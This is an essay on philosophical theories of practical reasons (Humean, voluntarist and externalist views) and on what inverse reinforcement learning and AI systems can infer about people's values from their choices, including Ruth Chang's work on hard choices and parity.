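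De Font-Reaulx takes values to be psychological facts, and says readers may substitute "desires" or "preferences". He argues that many of our values are instrumental, meaning that we value one thing because we expect it to help with another. If so, an observer can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, de Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, whom he has never met, would rather not find a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin probably values, such as his health.

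His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. If we know that she wants to avoid the flu and believes the vaccine helps, we can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably do it. If we instead start from seeing her get vaccinated, we can infer that she values vaccination, and from this that she wants to avoid the flu.

De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for the value V of an outcome o. Let r(o) be the value that o has for the person in itself, and let x₁ to xₙ be the further outcomes that she thinks o affects:

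V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The impact of o on an outcome x is the difference that o makes to what she can expect with respect to x. If ¬x means that x doesn't happen, and P is her own estimate of probability, then:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

Suppose Miriam assigns −100 to catching the flu and 0 to avoiding it. She thinks her risk is 4% with the vaccine and 10% without it. Her expected loss is 4 with the vaccine and 10 without it, so the impact is +6. If the injection itself is slightly unpleasant, with r = −1, being vaccinated has a total value of 5 for her. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be zero, the total would be −1, and she would not get vaccinated.

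De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities should concern what would happen *if* she were vaccinated, not what tends to accompany vaccination. If careful people get vaccinated and also wash their hands, the simple formula could overstate the vaccine's benefits by including those of handwashing.

### Reward and value

Being vaccinated has a negative reward (r) for Miriam but a positive value (V). De Font-Reaulx argues that researchers in inverse reinforcement learning tend to confuse the two because they treat a reward function like an economist's utility function. A utility function can show that Miriam values both vaccination and health, but not that she values vaccination because of health. A program given data on her clinic visit might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then be wrong about her psychology and unable to work out that she also wants to avoid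 the flu.

This criticism applies to some methods more than others. A reward function can assign its rewards to later states, so a program whose model of the world included the flu could in principle attach the reward to staying well. But Miriam's visit to the clinic wouldn't show that the reward belongs there, because potential shaping, which changes a reward function without changing the best behaviour, can move reward from an end to a step on the way to it. To tell the end from the step, an observer needs to see what Miriam does when the step no longer leads to the end. If a blood test persuades her that she is immune and she cancels the appointment, she probably wanted the vaccination only as a means.

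The observer also needs to know what Miriam believes. Perhaps she doesn't fear the flu but thinks her employer requires the injection. De Font-Reaulx would use prior information about a person's beliefs and values to judge which explanation is most likely, so his method adds to the assumptions an interpreter needs and doesn't replace them.

The formula does clearly represent one kind of correction. Suppose Miriam has read that the vaccine has no effect, and puts her risk at 10% either way. The vaccine's value for her is then −1. If we keep her rewards but use the accurate probabilities, we get 5 again. The −1 predicts what she will do, and the 5 is closer to what Williams would say she has reason to do. De Font-Reaulx doesn't say which value a machine should act on. He ends with the open question of whether it should help a person smoke if they do so only because they falsely believe that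 smoking hardly affects their health.

Better probabilities don't correct r itself, which might change if Miriam imagined an outcome more vividly. An observer also can't infer every value from other values. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's remark that a man may exercise for the sake of his health, and want health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason why he hates pain. The method works best if most people have only a few basic values like this, which they can't explain by other values. De Font-Reaulx cites many neuroscience studies suggesting that people compute expected value in a common currency. These studies are good evidence that values have an instrumental structure, but they don't show that people have few basic values. People may care about tigers or Liverpool's results for their own sake, and an observer would have to learn those values one at a time.

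### The man who turns on radios

Critics of the Humean view doubt that these stopping points can be a source of reasons. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on every radio he sees that is off. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Quinn thought this disposition gives him no reason to turn on a radio. If a desire is just a disposition to act, then no desire would seem to give anyone a reason to act.

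The man with the radios raises a different difficulty from the saucer of mud. We can understand quite well what he will do, but the objection is that being disposed to do it doesn't give him a reason to do it.

A Humean can reply that the man has a disposition but not a desire. Hubin thinks that to value something is to be in a state with typical causes, effects on behaviour and connections with other mental states. Smith says that a final desire includes dispositions both to bring something about and to be pleased by it. The man has only the behaviour. He isn't disappointed when a radio turns out to be broken, and he takes no pleasure in the ones that work.

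Now suppose that silent radios do distress him, and that he is relieved when they come on. Most people would then agree that he has some reason to turn them on, much as a collector has a reason to complete a set. Quinn's defenders can say that this reason comes from the relief, which is worth having, and not from the desire. The Humean will answer that relief gives him a reason only because he wants it. The revised case can't settle this, because the man has both the desire and the relief.

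The Humean's reply also creates a problem for anyone who infers desires from choices. The man turns on the same radios whether he has a mere disposition or a desire, and inverse reinforcement learning would assign a high reward to a radio being on in both cases. If only the desire gives him a reason, an observer also has to look for signs of pleasure and disappointment.

### Can anyone fail to pursue their own ends?

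In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) attacks the part of the Humean view that seems safest, the idea that we ought to take the means to our ends. She argues that Humeans can't explain how this principle could guide anyone, because on their view nobody can violate it, and a principle that can't be violated doesn't tell anyone what to do. As she reads Hume, a person's end is whatever he wants most, and his actions show what he wants most. If he seems to act against his end, an observer has to conclude that he had a different end.

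In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) compares such a principle to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who insists on obedience and therefore commands only what will happen anyway. When the little prince asks for a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to order one for about twenty to eight that evening.

Hubin agrees that the problem is real for anyone who *defines* preference by choice. Such a person can't even accuse people of inconsistency, as Broome's argument also suggests. Suppose a man at a spa pays a dollar each time to move from the jacuzzi to the sauna, then to the pool and back to the jacuzzi, because he enjoys the variety. He behaves just like someone with circular preferences.

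But Hubin thinks a Humean should treat choice only as evidence of preference. Korsgaard describes a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. If her choice defined her end, we would have to say that she wanted to avoid the ride. A Humean can also consider that she travelled to the park, told her friends she would ride and was furious with herself afterwards, and conclude that she wanted to ride but failed to act on that desire. Her walking away is evidence against this conclusion, but the other evidence can outweigh it.

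This answers the charge that nobody can violate the principle, but a second difficulty remains. If the woman made a mistake by walking away, the principle that she ought to take the means to her ends seems to apply to her whatever she wants, so its authority doesn't appear to come from any of her desires. Korsgaard concludes that it must come from the agent's autonomy, and that no one is required to take the means to her ends unless some ends are themselves required. Hubin would reply that the link between ends and means is part of the concept of a reason, so every theory relies on it and Humeans have no special obligation to justify it.

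Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, defends the Humean view more radically, by denying that there is any such command of reason. He argues that a genuine command must be possible to violate, yet so plainly reasonable that no one could intelligibly challenge it. He then tries to state the principle in a way that meets both conditions.

The instrumental principle can't be that we ought to take the means to whatever we *desire*. Someone who values world peace and believes that only slaughtering half the world's population would achieve it doesn't have to start killing or stop valuing peace. The principle also can't simply be that we ought to take the means to whatever we *intend*. A man who intends to give his wife a sapphire ring, and finds that he could get one only by stealing it, should give up the plan. Finlay thinks the best version is that we ought either to intend what we believe to be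 the necessary means or to stop intending the end.

That is plainly reasonable, but Finlay argues that nobody can violate it, because intending an end means intending to do what will bring it about. Suppose someone intends to spot the kitten on a dark floor so he doesn't step on it, and believes he has to turn on the light to see it. As long as he has both the intention and the belief, he will plan to turn on the light. Apparent violations, on Finlay's view, are changes of mind. A smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then knowingly lights a cigarette has abandoned the resolution, even if he still wishes he could keep it.

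Finlay therefore accepts much of what Korsgaard says about Hume but denies that it is a problem. He thinks people who say "if you want this, you ought to do that" are giving information about means. Someone watching a crime documentary may say that the murderer should have used a gun, without thinking that the murderer had any reason to kill that others ought to respect. The viewer is briefly taking up the murderer's point of view. *Internal and external reasons* can be read similarly, and *Internalism From the Ethnographic Stance* (2025) connects Williams's view with his later interest in imaginatively adopting a perspective without endorsing it.

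The argument that violations are impossible is less secure than the rest. Finlay says he can't imagine the smoker lighting up while still intending never to smoke again, but others may find this easy to imagine. He also considers people who still have an intention in the background but overlook it in a moment of passion. He suggests that they have momentarily forgotten the intention, or that they no longer really have it at that moment. Both descriptions are possible, but neither is obviously better than saying that they failed to do what they intended.

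Finlay's account still has a useful consequence for observers. If "ought" always refers to some end, there may be no single answer to what the smoker ought to do. He ought to light up relative to his craving, but ought not to relative to his settled wish to stop. Finlay suggests that when we call him irrational, we are speaking relative to his more stable desires. An observer would learn little about those in a single evening, so she would have to follow him for months to see which ones last. She would also have to decide that the lasting desires should guide her when she helps him. Finlay's theory explains what she is doing when she decides this, but doesn't require her to do it.

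Sometimes a person may have no settled desire to infer. Hubin doubts that someone who asks herself whether to do what morality requires is always trying to discover what she already wants. She may be trying out a way of valuing things, as we entertain a hypothesis to see where it leads, and she may partly create her own point of view by adopting it. Hubin thinks a Humean would distort this activity by describing it as research into existing desires. In such a case, even a thorough study of her past choices would not reveal the desire, because she would not yet have formed it.

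## If reasons come from the will, what can choices reveal?

Voluntarists think at least some of our reasons come from the kind of activity Hubin describes, in which a person partly creates her own point of view. On their view, wanting something gives a person only a candidate for a reason, which she can accept or reject. If they are right, someone who infers values from choices should look for what a person endorses, which may differ from what she does and what she wants, even when she is fully informed.

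Suppose the woman who lights a cigarette on 73% of evenings enjoys smoking, knows the risks, and would still want to smoke after imagining the consequences as vividly as she can. Williams would say she has some reason to smoke. Korsgaard would also ask whether the woman can endorse acting on the desire. The woman has to answer from her practical identity, the description under which she values herself. She may refuse to count the pleasure of smoking as a reason if she values herself as a singer, but accept it if she values herself as someone who enjoys pleasures as they come. Most people have several such identities, and Korsgaard thinks their obligations come from what those identities rule out.

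If the singer smokes anyway, a voluntarist can say that her will has failed, even if she has made no mistake about cigarettes or herself. In the formula for the smoker's choices, D stood for what she values and c for her craving. A Humean would include her lasting, well-informed enjoyment in D, while Korsgaard would include it in c unless the singer endorses it. The two could agree about everything she does and feels and still disagree about what belongs in D.

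### What endorsement looks like from outside

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, describes a psychological state he calls a self-governing policy, which an observer could look for. Chang explains this as a policy of treating a desire as a justification for action. (In machine learning, by contrast, a policy specifies what someone does.) The singer might have a policy of giving her craving no weight when she decides how to spend an evening, and still break it on most evenings.

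A policy of this kind is general and tends to last, so it should show up in more than one choice. The singer might give away her spare packet, avoid the friends she smokes with, treat a cigarette as a lapse to explain, or never mention the craving when she justifies her plans. Any one of these signs can mislead, since she may have given away the packet because her landlord complained. Together they are better evidence than the 73%, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to them, because it covers everything she would do or say. Bratman offers a hypothesis about how people plan, and the observer still has to assume that it is true of the singer.

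A self-governing policy is also not by itself a reason. Chang points out that someone could have a policy of treating his desire to take advantage of people as a justification for lying and stealing. An observer could discover this policy and use it to predict what he does without concluding that he has any reason to steal.

### The Mafioso

Korsgaard can't separate endorsement from reasons so easily, because she thinks reasons come from endorsement. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso could then give himself a reason to murder a rival by willing it, and it seems clear that he has no such reason. Chang notes that Samuel Clarke made the same complaint about Hobbes three centuries ago, and that Charlotte Brontë's Jane Eyre makes it to Mr Rochester when he announces that he has passed a law for himself. Jane tells him that fallible humans shouldn't claim the power to say "Let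 it be right" of any strange line of action.

In her reply to Cohen, Korsgaard accepts that the Mafioso is in a sense bound by his code as long as he endorses it. But she thinks he has stopped reflecting too early. If he asks why his identity as a Mafioso matters, he will find that it matters because he is a human being, who needs some identity in order to have reasons. He must therefore value his own humanity. Korsgaard argues that he must then value other people's humanity too, because reasons are not private to the person who has them, and that he can't do this and keep his identity as a killer.

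Most critics resist the step from the Mafioso valuing his own humanity to his valuing other people's, since he seems able to value himself as a chooser of ends and remain indifferent to other choosers. Chang calls constraints of this kind notoriously problematic. If Korsgaard's reply works, it also changes what an observer has to infer. She would need to find out what the Mafioso would endorse at the end of reflection, and his present loyalties might be a bad guide to that. But she could know some of his reasons without watching him, because reflection would lead everyone to value humanity. Smith's argument about ideal agents had a similar result.

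### When given reasons run out

Chang gives the will a much smaller role. She divides reasons into given reasons, which come from normative facts or from desires, and will-based (voluntarist) reasons, which a person creates. In 2009 she called the theory hierarchical voluntarism, because a person can create reasons only when her given reasons don't determine what she should do. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she calls it hybrid voluntarism and specifies that the given reasons must be on a par, meaning that the options are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

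Chang's argument starts from two imagined decisions. In the first, you could become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. You have pictured both lives, weighed everything and asked people whose judgement you trust, and you are practically certain that your reasons favour neither. Practical certainty is certainty good enough for the decision at hand. For example, you can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights that it would be silly to go home and check. It would still be odd to pick a career the way you might pick between two cans of soup, and it seems sensible to keep deliberating. In the second decision, you choose between chicken pot pie and roasted squab for dinner, and again you are practically certain that your reasons favour neither. This time it seems fine to pick one and odd to go on agonising.

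The reasons have the same structure in both cases, so something else must explain the difference. The explanation can't be that you should recheck your assessment of the reasons, because you are already as certain as the decision requires. Nor can it simply be that careers matter more. If the importance of the decision bears on which career to choose, you have already included it among the reasons that ran out. If it doesn't, Chang thinks it is no more relevant than the colour of your shoes.

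Her solution is that deliberation has two stages. In the first, you try to discover which reasons you have. In the second, you decide which considerations to *make* into reasons. You might take the thrill of performing as a reason to join the circus, and this new reason, added to the given ones, may make the circus the career you have most reason to choose. You could even make a reason out of something previously irrelevant, such as your cousin's whim that you should join or your secret delight in wearing sequins.

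Willing a consideration to be a reason is importantly different from simply willing one of the options. Chang criticises a suggestion she finds in Joseph Raz's work, where he imagines someone choosing between a banana, which has potassium, and a pear, which has vitamin C. If the reasons run out and the person then wills to have the banana, the potassium is no better a reason than before, and treating it as decisive would count it twice. Willing an option can even make it worse. If you must either betray a friend or cause a stranger pain, willing that the stranger suffer doesn't improve the case for hurting him.

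Chang's own proposal can look like double counting too, since the thrill of the trapeze was already a given reason. She replies that one fact can provide two reasons if it has two sources, just as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on the same object. But this reply works only if the will is a second source, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that.

Creating reasons is also how people make what Chang calls their rational identities. A person's rational identity consists of the reasons that determine what she should do, across all the choices she might face. Unlike Korsgaard's practical identity, it isn't a self-image, and people can be wrong about it. Someone who thinks of herself as shy may have most reason to go bungee jumping. Chang imagines a double who starts with the same given reasons as her. Chang takes the sight of a rare steam train as a reason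 and her double takes the sight of a rare stamp, so they end up with reason to spend their weekends differently. Picking seems appropriate for dinners because they don't usually shape a person's rational identity as careers do, though a world-class chef might be an exception.

The Mafioso can't use this power against his rival, because his given reasons count against the murder and so have not run out. Chang adds that creating reasons arbitrarily is not wrong in itself. Nobody would object if a person's will settled only whether she had more reason to tie her shoelaces with one loop or with two. People object to the Mafioso's reason because it would justify something terrible.

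This answer depends on which given reasons the Mafioso has. Chang leaves open whether given reasons come from normative facts or from desires. If they come only from desires, and he cares about nothing but power, his given reasons may favour the murder before he wills anything. Restricting the will therefore protects the rival only if something else already rules out killing him.

### Can willing create a reason?

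Even with this restriction, many philosophers find the theory hard to believe. Willing something to be the case doesn't usually make it so, and it is mysterious how your will could make sequins count in favour of a career.

Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, argues that promising doesn't by itself show that we can create reasons by willing. If you promise to wash someone's car, you have a reason to wash it, but we can explain that reason by a principle that people should do what they promise. Similar principles explain why you should swerve if a boulder falls into your path, or make amends if you punch someone in the nose. You can choose whether to throw a punch or make a promise, but not what doing so gives you reason to do. T. M. Scanlon explains promising by such a principle without attributing any special power to the will. Chang concludes that if our reasons are ever really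 up to us, willing must itself be what *makes* a consideration a reason, rather than just another event that gives us a reason under some principle.

She argues for this briefly in *Hard Choices*. When you commit yourself to a person or a cause, she claims, you will something to be a reason, and this can't be reduced to believing, desiring, intending or planning. Willing something to be a reason presupposes that you can make it one, just as stipulating what a word means presupposes that people can give words meanings. It would be strange if a principle that doesn't depend on the will gave you reasons on condition that you did something that presupposes you can create reasons yourself. So *if* commitments change our reasons, they do so by being the source of new ones.

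The argument leaves the "if" undefended. People who cast spells presuppose that spells can work, but that doesn't show that they can. A Humean can describe the change in a new philosophy student without appealing to any special power. The student makes plans, tells her parents, comes to care more about the subject and would be ashamed to give up, and all of this affects which of her desires a career in philosophy would satisfy. Chang would reply that none of it amounts to a commitment, but an observer who had found all of it would struggle to say what else to look for.

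Chang's best reply to the mystery may be that we don't want the alternative. If all our reasons came from desires or normative facts, being rational would only mean finding out what those reasons require and doing it. It would never be up to us, even within limits, which of two good lives we had most reason to lead. This explains why someone might hope the theory is true, though a Humean can reply that people shape their lives well enough by coming to care about things.

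### The small-improvement test

The theory applies only to hard choices, so an observer needs a way to recognise one. Chang uses a test that philosophers have developed since the 1970s. Suppose you are offered apple pie (x) or lemon sorbet (y), and all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You try both, and neither does. The waiter then adds whipped cream to the pie, which gives x-plus. The reasoning runs as follows:

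1. Neither x nor y is better than the other.
2. x-plus is better than x.
3. x-plus is not better than y.
4. If x and y were equally good, anything better than x would also be better than y, so x-plus would be better than y.
5. This contradicts the third step, so x and y are not equally good.

If the first three steps are true, the pie is neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good. Chang uses taste because your own judgement settles what tastes better to you, so it is hard to blame the result on missing information. She thinks the same could be true of a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. She also cites work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make such judgements.

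The test doesn't show that the two desserts are on a par, so Chang has to argue for parity separately. The desserts could be incomparable, meaning that no comparison in tastiness holds between them. Broome thinks cases like this come from vagueness in what counts as better. Others think that one option is better but we can't tell which.

She starts from the difference in value between two things. The difference in tastiness between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud favours the sorbet. The difference between the sorbet and an identical sorbet is zero. The difference between sorbet and pie, she suggests, favours neither but is not zero, because one is tart and refreshing while the other is sweet and comforting. Two things can be on a par when they are very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood overall, like an original but undeveloped essay and a solid but derivative one that both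 deserve a B. Each relation has its own rational response:

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | No | No | Pick either |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | There is no difference to assess | There is no difference to assess | Plump for one |

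Chang rejects incomparability as an account of hard choices mainly because people seem to settle them rationally instead of plumping, which in her sense means selecting something without any guidance from reason. People also sometimes conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options. An opponent such as Raz can reply that a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no stronger reason against it, so people can choose rationally between incomparable things too. Chang's argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who already thinks that reason can do more in hard choices than permit both options.

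An observer who sees only choices faces a further difficulty, because a diner who judges that neither dessert tastes better may still have to order one. Her repeated orders still carry some information. In the standard model of noisily rational choice, if pie and sorbet had the same reward, she would choose pie with cream over sorbet exactly as often as over plain pie. Suppose she always chooses pie with cream over plain pie, but chooses sorbet about half the time when the alternative is either pie. No assignment of one fixed reward to each dessert can explain this pattern in that model.

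Several explanations could still fit the pattern. She may find the desserts on a par or incomparable, and pick one arbitrarily. She may want something tart on some days and something sweet on others, with a clear preference each time. Or she may find it easy to compare one pie with another but hard to compare a pie with a sorbet. And if she always takes whichever dessert is nearer to her, an observer who never moves the plates will record a strict preference she doesn't have.

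The test has another limit when applied to careers, because what a person prefers can differ from what is better for her. A student who prefers neither law nor philosophy, even after a small rise in the lawyer's salary, may have overlooked something that makes one of them better. Her answers would show that her preferences don't rank the two careers, but showing that her *reasons* were on a par would take a further argument.

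### Before, during and after a commitment

Chang describes a student deciding between law, which offers financial security, and philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement, when the given reasons for the two careers are on a par. If reasons come from the will, there is not yet a fact about which career she has most reason to choose, so even an observer who knew everything about her could not find one. This differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which many reward functions fit the same behaviour and the data can't show which one is right. An observer who had all the data and knew exactly how the student thinks would still be wrong to name either career.

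Even if a machine correctly predicts on Monday that the student will commit herself to philosophy on Tuesday, on Chang's theory she still has no will-based reason on Monday, because the commitment itself creates the reason. Someone who declined the law school's offer for her on Monday would not go against her given reasons, and might even get her the career she was about to choose. But that person would have acted on a reason she did not yet have, and would have taken away the choice in which she could create it.

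Her choice of philosophy doesn't show how she made it. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the same problem with a choice between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily because he found neither city better, or found the choice hard and come to prefer Lisbon by deliberating. A machine trained on records of where people go can't distinguish these cases.

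Chang adds that a person can also drift, which means intentionally taking an option without putting herself behind any feature of it. A student may drift into law because it is the safest course or will please her parents, and Chang says many law students do drift. Drifting is a rational response when the options are on a par, so an observer can't identify drifters by looking for mistakes. Commitments are also easy to miss, because they need no ceremony or witness and, unlike promises, don't depend on anyone else understanding them. Someone can commit herself to a life with George, until then only a fling, and withdraw the commitment a moment later.

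What people do afterwards gives better evidence. If the student has committed herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, she should lose interest in a post that offers the title and the salary but only administrative work. If she drifted into the subject because she liked the town, she might take the post. But she could also turn down a law firm's improved offer out of habit, or because she has already paid for the degree. An observer would need to see which features of the career she pursues when she can't have them all, much as the observer had to see whether Miriam still wanted a vaccination after learning that she was immune.

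Asking people what they value also carries a risk, because the question may prompt them to make a new commitment. Suppose a careers adviser insists that the undecided student say which matters more to her, security or excitement. After some thought, she answers, "Excitement." She may be reporting something she already valued, or she may have just committed herself. In the second case, the adviser has learned what she now has reason to do, but she didn't have that reason before the adviser asked. A different question, or the same one on another day, might have led to the opposite answer, and neither answer would have been a mistake.

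Even an arbitrary pick can change a person's later reasons. Chang considers someone who has sufficient reason to choose either x or y, and picks y. He is then offered x-minus, which is slightly worse than x, in exchange for y. On its own, x-minus is also neither better nor worse than y. But if he accepts, he will end up with x-minus when he could have had x, so he now arguably has most reason to keep y. Chang doesn't count this as creating a reason, because it follows from a pick that was effectively a coin toss. But an experimenter who offers someone a series of such choices and treats the answers as separate measurements of the same values would misread the later ones.

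Most methods of inferring rewards assume that a person's reward function stays the same while someone observes their choices. This is often a reasonable simplification for given reasons. If some reasons come from the will, the assumption fails in the decisions that people find hardest, partly because someone has asked them to decide. On Korsgaard's view, this problem could arise in any choice, since every reason depends on endorsement. Chang limits it to choices between options on a par, though she thinks these range from hairstyles and desserts to marriage.

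### Machines that find no choice hard

Chang now leads a project at Oxford that applies this theory to artificial intelligence. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, the project has a UK government grant for AI safety research and aims to change how AI systems handle decisions that involve values. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says current systems are built on the assumption that one option must always be better than, worse than or as good as another, so they force an answer in hard choices. She wants designers to build systems that recognise a hard choice and hand it back to a person, who can then commit to an option.

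Her interviewer objected that such a system would go wrong only in hard cases, where neither option is a bad one. Chang replied with the example of well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a certain person and move to a certain city. None of these has to be a bad choice, but a child who always followed their advice would become the person the parents wanted and give up part of her own agency. On this account, the harm lies in who made the choice, and it might never show up in a record of how good the outcomes were. Someone who doubts that the will creates reasons can still dislike the prospect, since people also want to run their own lives, but can't object that the system ignored a reason only a commitment could have created.

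Stephen Downes, responding on his website to a column by Chang, objects that deep learning systems don't assume a decision has only two possibilities, and that they weigh many complex ones just as people do. He is right about how they reach an answer, but this doesn't settle whether they can represent options as on a par, because a system may weigh a thousand considerations and then combine them into a single score.

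Wang examines that last step. He calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is preferred and they are not equal, whether or not they are on a par in Chang's sense. (Chang uses the word for things that share no unit of measurement, and notes that one of them can still be clearly better.) Systems that pursue several objectives usually work in one of two ways. Many give each objective a weight and add up the results. A self-driving car, for example, may score each path on safety, comfort and progress, and follow the one with the best total. Given any two totals, either one is better or they are equal, so no two options are incommensurable for such a system.

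Other systems list the Pareto front, the set of options where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of allocation policies and compared them on deaths, fairness between regions and transport distance. The researchers discarded any policy that another beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. This resembles what Chang asks for, but Wang points out that the list doesn't show which of the remaining choices are hard. For example, a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges would both be on the list. A shopper may prefer one, be indifferent, or find them incommensurable, but the list is the same in each case.

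Wang thinks that large language models need separate treatment because they can say that a choice is hard and explain why. He argues that they are playing the role of someone who decides, but don't have the objectives that make the choice hard. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives holiday advice. It is less convincing for a system that also books the flight, because for the traveller's purposes that system has made a choice. Wang's stronger argument is that behaviour can't settle whether a choice is hard for a machine, any more than it can for a person. A model that gives each option a 50% chance may treat them as equal or incommensurable, or may be uncertain.

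He also proposes a remedy. Drawing on work by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, he suggests giving a system several sets of weights, each representing one permissible way to trade the objectives off. The system has a preference only if all of them agree. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for low cost and 4 for architecture, Barcelona scores 4 and 8, and the system uses two sets of weights:

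| Weights (cost, architecture) | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon with cost score 9 | Lisbon with cost score 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

The two sets of weights rank the original cities differently, so the system reports a hard choice. Making Lisbon slightly cheaper raises its score under both sets, but they still rank it differently against Barcelona, so the system passes the small-improvement test. When Lisbon's cost score reaches 11, both sets rank Lisbon higher and the choice is easy.

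The example shows that the limitation applies to systems with a single score, not to optimisation in general, since each row is an ordinary weighted sum. But someone has to decide which weights are permissible, and widening the range takes the share of hard choices from almost none to almost all. The same table could also describe a traveller who has exact weights that the system lacks. Wang insists that this case is different because it has a correct answer to discover. But the arithmetic is identical, and a system that can't distinguish the two cases can't determine whether to ask the traveller for information or for a decision.

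Wang and Chang also disagree about what a system should do after it identifies a hard choice. As Wang reports, Chang holds that the machine should stop and wait for human input. Wang objects that a car can't hand every hard choice to its driver without defeating its purpose and endangering people. He also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona. Both objections seem right for urgent or trivial choices, but they don't undermine Chang's proposal for slower decisions such as choosing a career.

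The remaining possibility is that the machine resolves the choice itself by changing its own objectives. Wang thinks no existing system can do this the way people do, because even systems that modify their own rewards work within a framework that humans designed. He is unsure whether anyone should try to build one that can, since its objectives might diverge from ours. If Chang is right about commitment, a machine that chose Lisbon this way would still not have given the traveller a new reason to go there.

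## If reasons are independent of us, what are choices evidence of?

An externalist would say that any reason the traveller has to visit Lisbon comes from features of the city, such as its architecture or its warm evenings, and not from his will or his desires. On this view, his choices are evidence of how he responds to reasons, and he may respond to them badly.

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, gives a version of this view. He admits that "counts in favour of" just means "is a reason for", and he thinks the concept of a reason, like those of time and necessity, can't be explained in other terms. He thinks the most important reasons are object-given, meaning that they come from facts about the object of a desire, the thing a person wants. If one of two ordeals would hurt more, that fact gives you a reason to prefer the other. On his view, your desire to avoid the worse ordeal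 adds nothing to this reason, because you have the same reason for the desire as for acting on it.

T. M. Scanlon holds a similar view, and adds an account of goodness that Parfit is inclined to accept. A drug is good if it is safe and effective. Those features are the reasons to take it, and its goodness isn't a further reason. Calling it good is a short way of saying that it has features of this kind. If that is right, a high number in a reward function could at best summarise a person's reasons, and to learn the reasons themselves we would have to look at the features behind the number.

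Externalists and Humeans often recommend the same actions, since most of what people want is in some way worth having. They disagree more about how strong a reason is. On most Humean theories, this depends on how strongly the person wants something, while for Parfit it depends on how worthwhile the thing is.

In *Normativity*, Parfit retells a story about a young Swiss guest of the philosopher R. M. Hare who read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that when we say something matters, we are expressing our concern about it, and the guest was plainly concerned about several things. Parfit thinks Hare didn't understand another sense of "matters", in which the guest could care about many things and still ask whether any of them mattered. If Parfit is right, an observer who has listed everything the guest cares about still has to find out which of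 those things are worth caring about, whereas on Hare's view there is no further fact about what matters to discover.

### Agony and future Tuesdays

Parfit's favourite argument against Humean theories, according to Sobel (2011), in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, concerns future agony. Parfit imagines knowing that some event will cause him a period of agony, but having no desire to avoid it, even after ideal deliberation. He then argues as follows:

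1. He has a reason now to avoid the agony.
2. On a Humean view, his reasons depend on what he wants now, or would want now after informed deliberation. Since none of these desires favours avoiding the agony, he has no reason to avoid it.
3. So the Humean view is false.

A Humean might object that anyone in agony wants it to stop. Parfit agrees, but the person will have that desire only when the agony comes. He makes the same point about a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future and still wouldn't after informed deliberation. If she gets lung cancer, the illness will frustrate many strong desires, but on the Humean view those later desires give her no reason to stop smoking today. If the woman who smokes on 73% of evenings is like this, an observer could correct all her factual mistakes and still find no present desire that protecting her later health would serve. Parfit would say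 that she has a reason to stop anyway, and that her indifference is a failure to respond to it.

Sobel accepts the first premise and denies the second. He thinks a Humean can adopt what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help your later self get it. The principle only requires people to serve their own concerns over time, whatever those turn out to be, and doesn't specify what is worth wanting. If Parfit insists that a theory with this principle no longer counts as subjectivist, Sobel would give up the label, since all reasons would still come ultimately from concerns that people have no reason to have.

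This seems a good reply in the case of agony, but the principle needs a limit. Someone who knows he will become vicious and later want to torture people would apparently have a reason now to help his later self do it. Sobel recognises that such cases are difficult and sets them aside. The principle also makes an observer's work harder, because she would have to infer desires that a person doesn't have yet and that his present choices may not reflect.

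Parfit's best-known example is a man who does not care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. He cares about the rest of his future as most people do, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. He would therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a slightly uncomfortable one on Wednesday.

Smith, in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, finds Parfit's arguments inadequate. As Sobel explains, Smith thinks the man draws an arbitrary distinction that makes his desires less coherent and unified than they could be, so ideal deliberation would remove his indifference. Parfit replies that we can't call the distinction arbitrary without making a claim about reasons. It is arbitrary to care less about a pain because it falls on a Tuesday, but not because it is milder, since only mildness gives us a reason to care less. Parfit thinks Humeans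 can't say this because they deny that we have object-given reasons. Broome raised much the same difficulty about Maurice's circular preferences.

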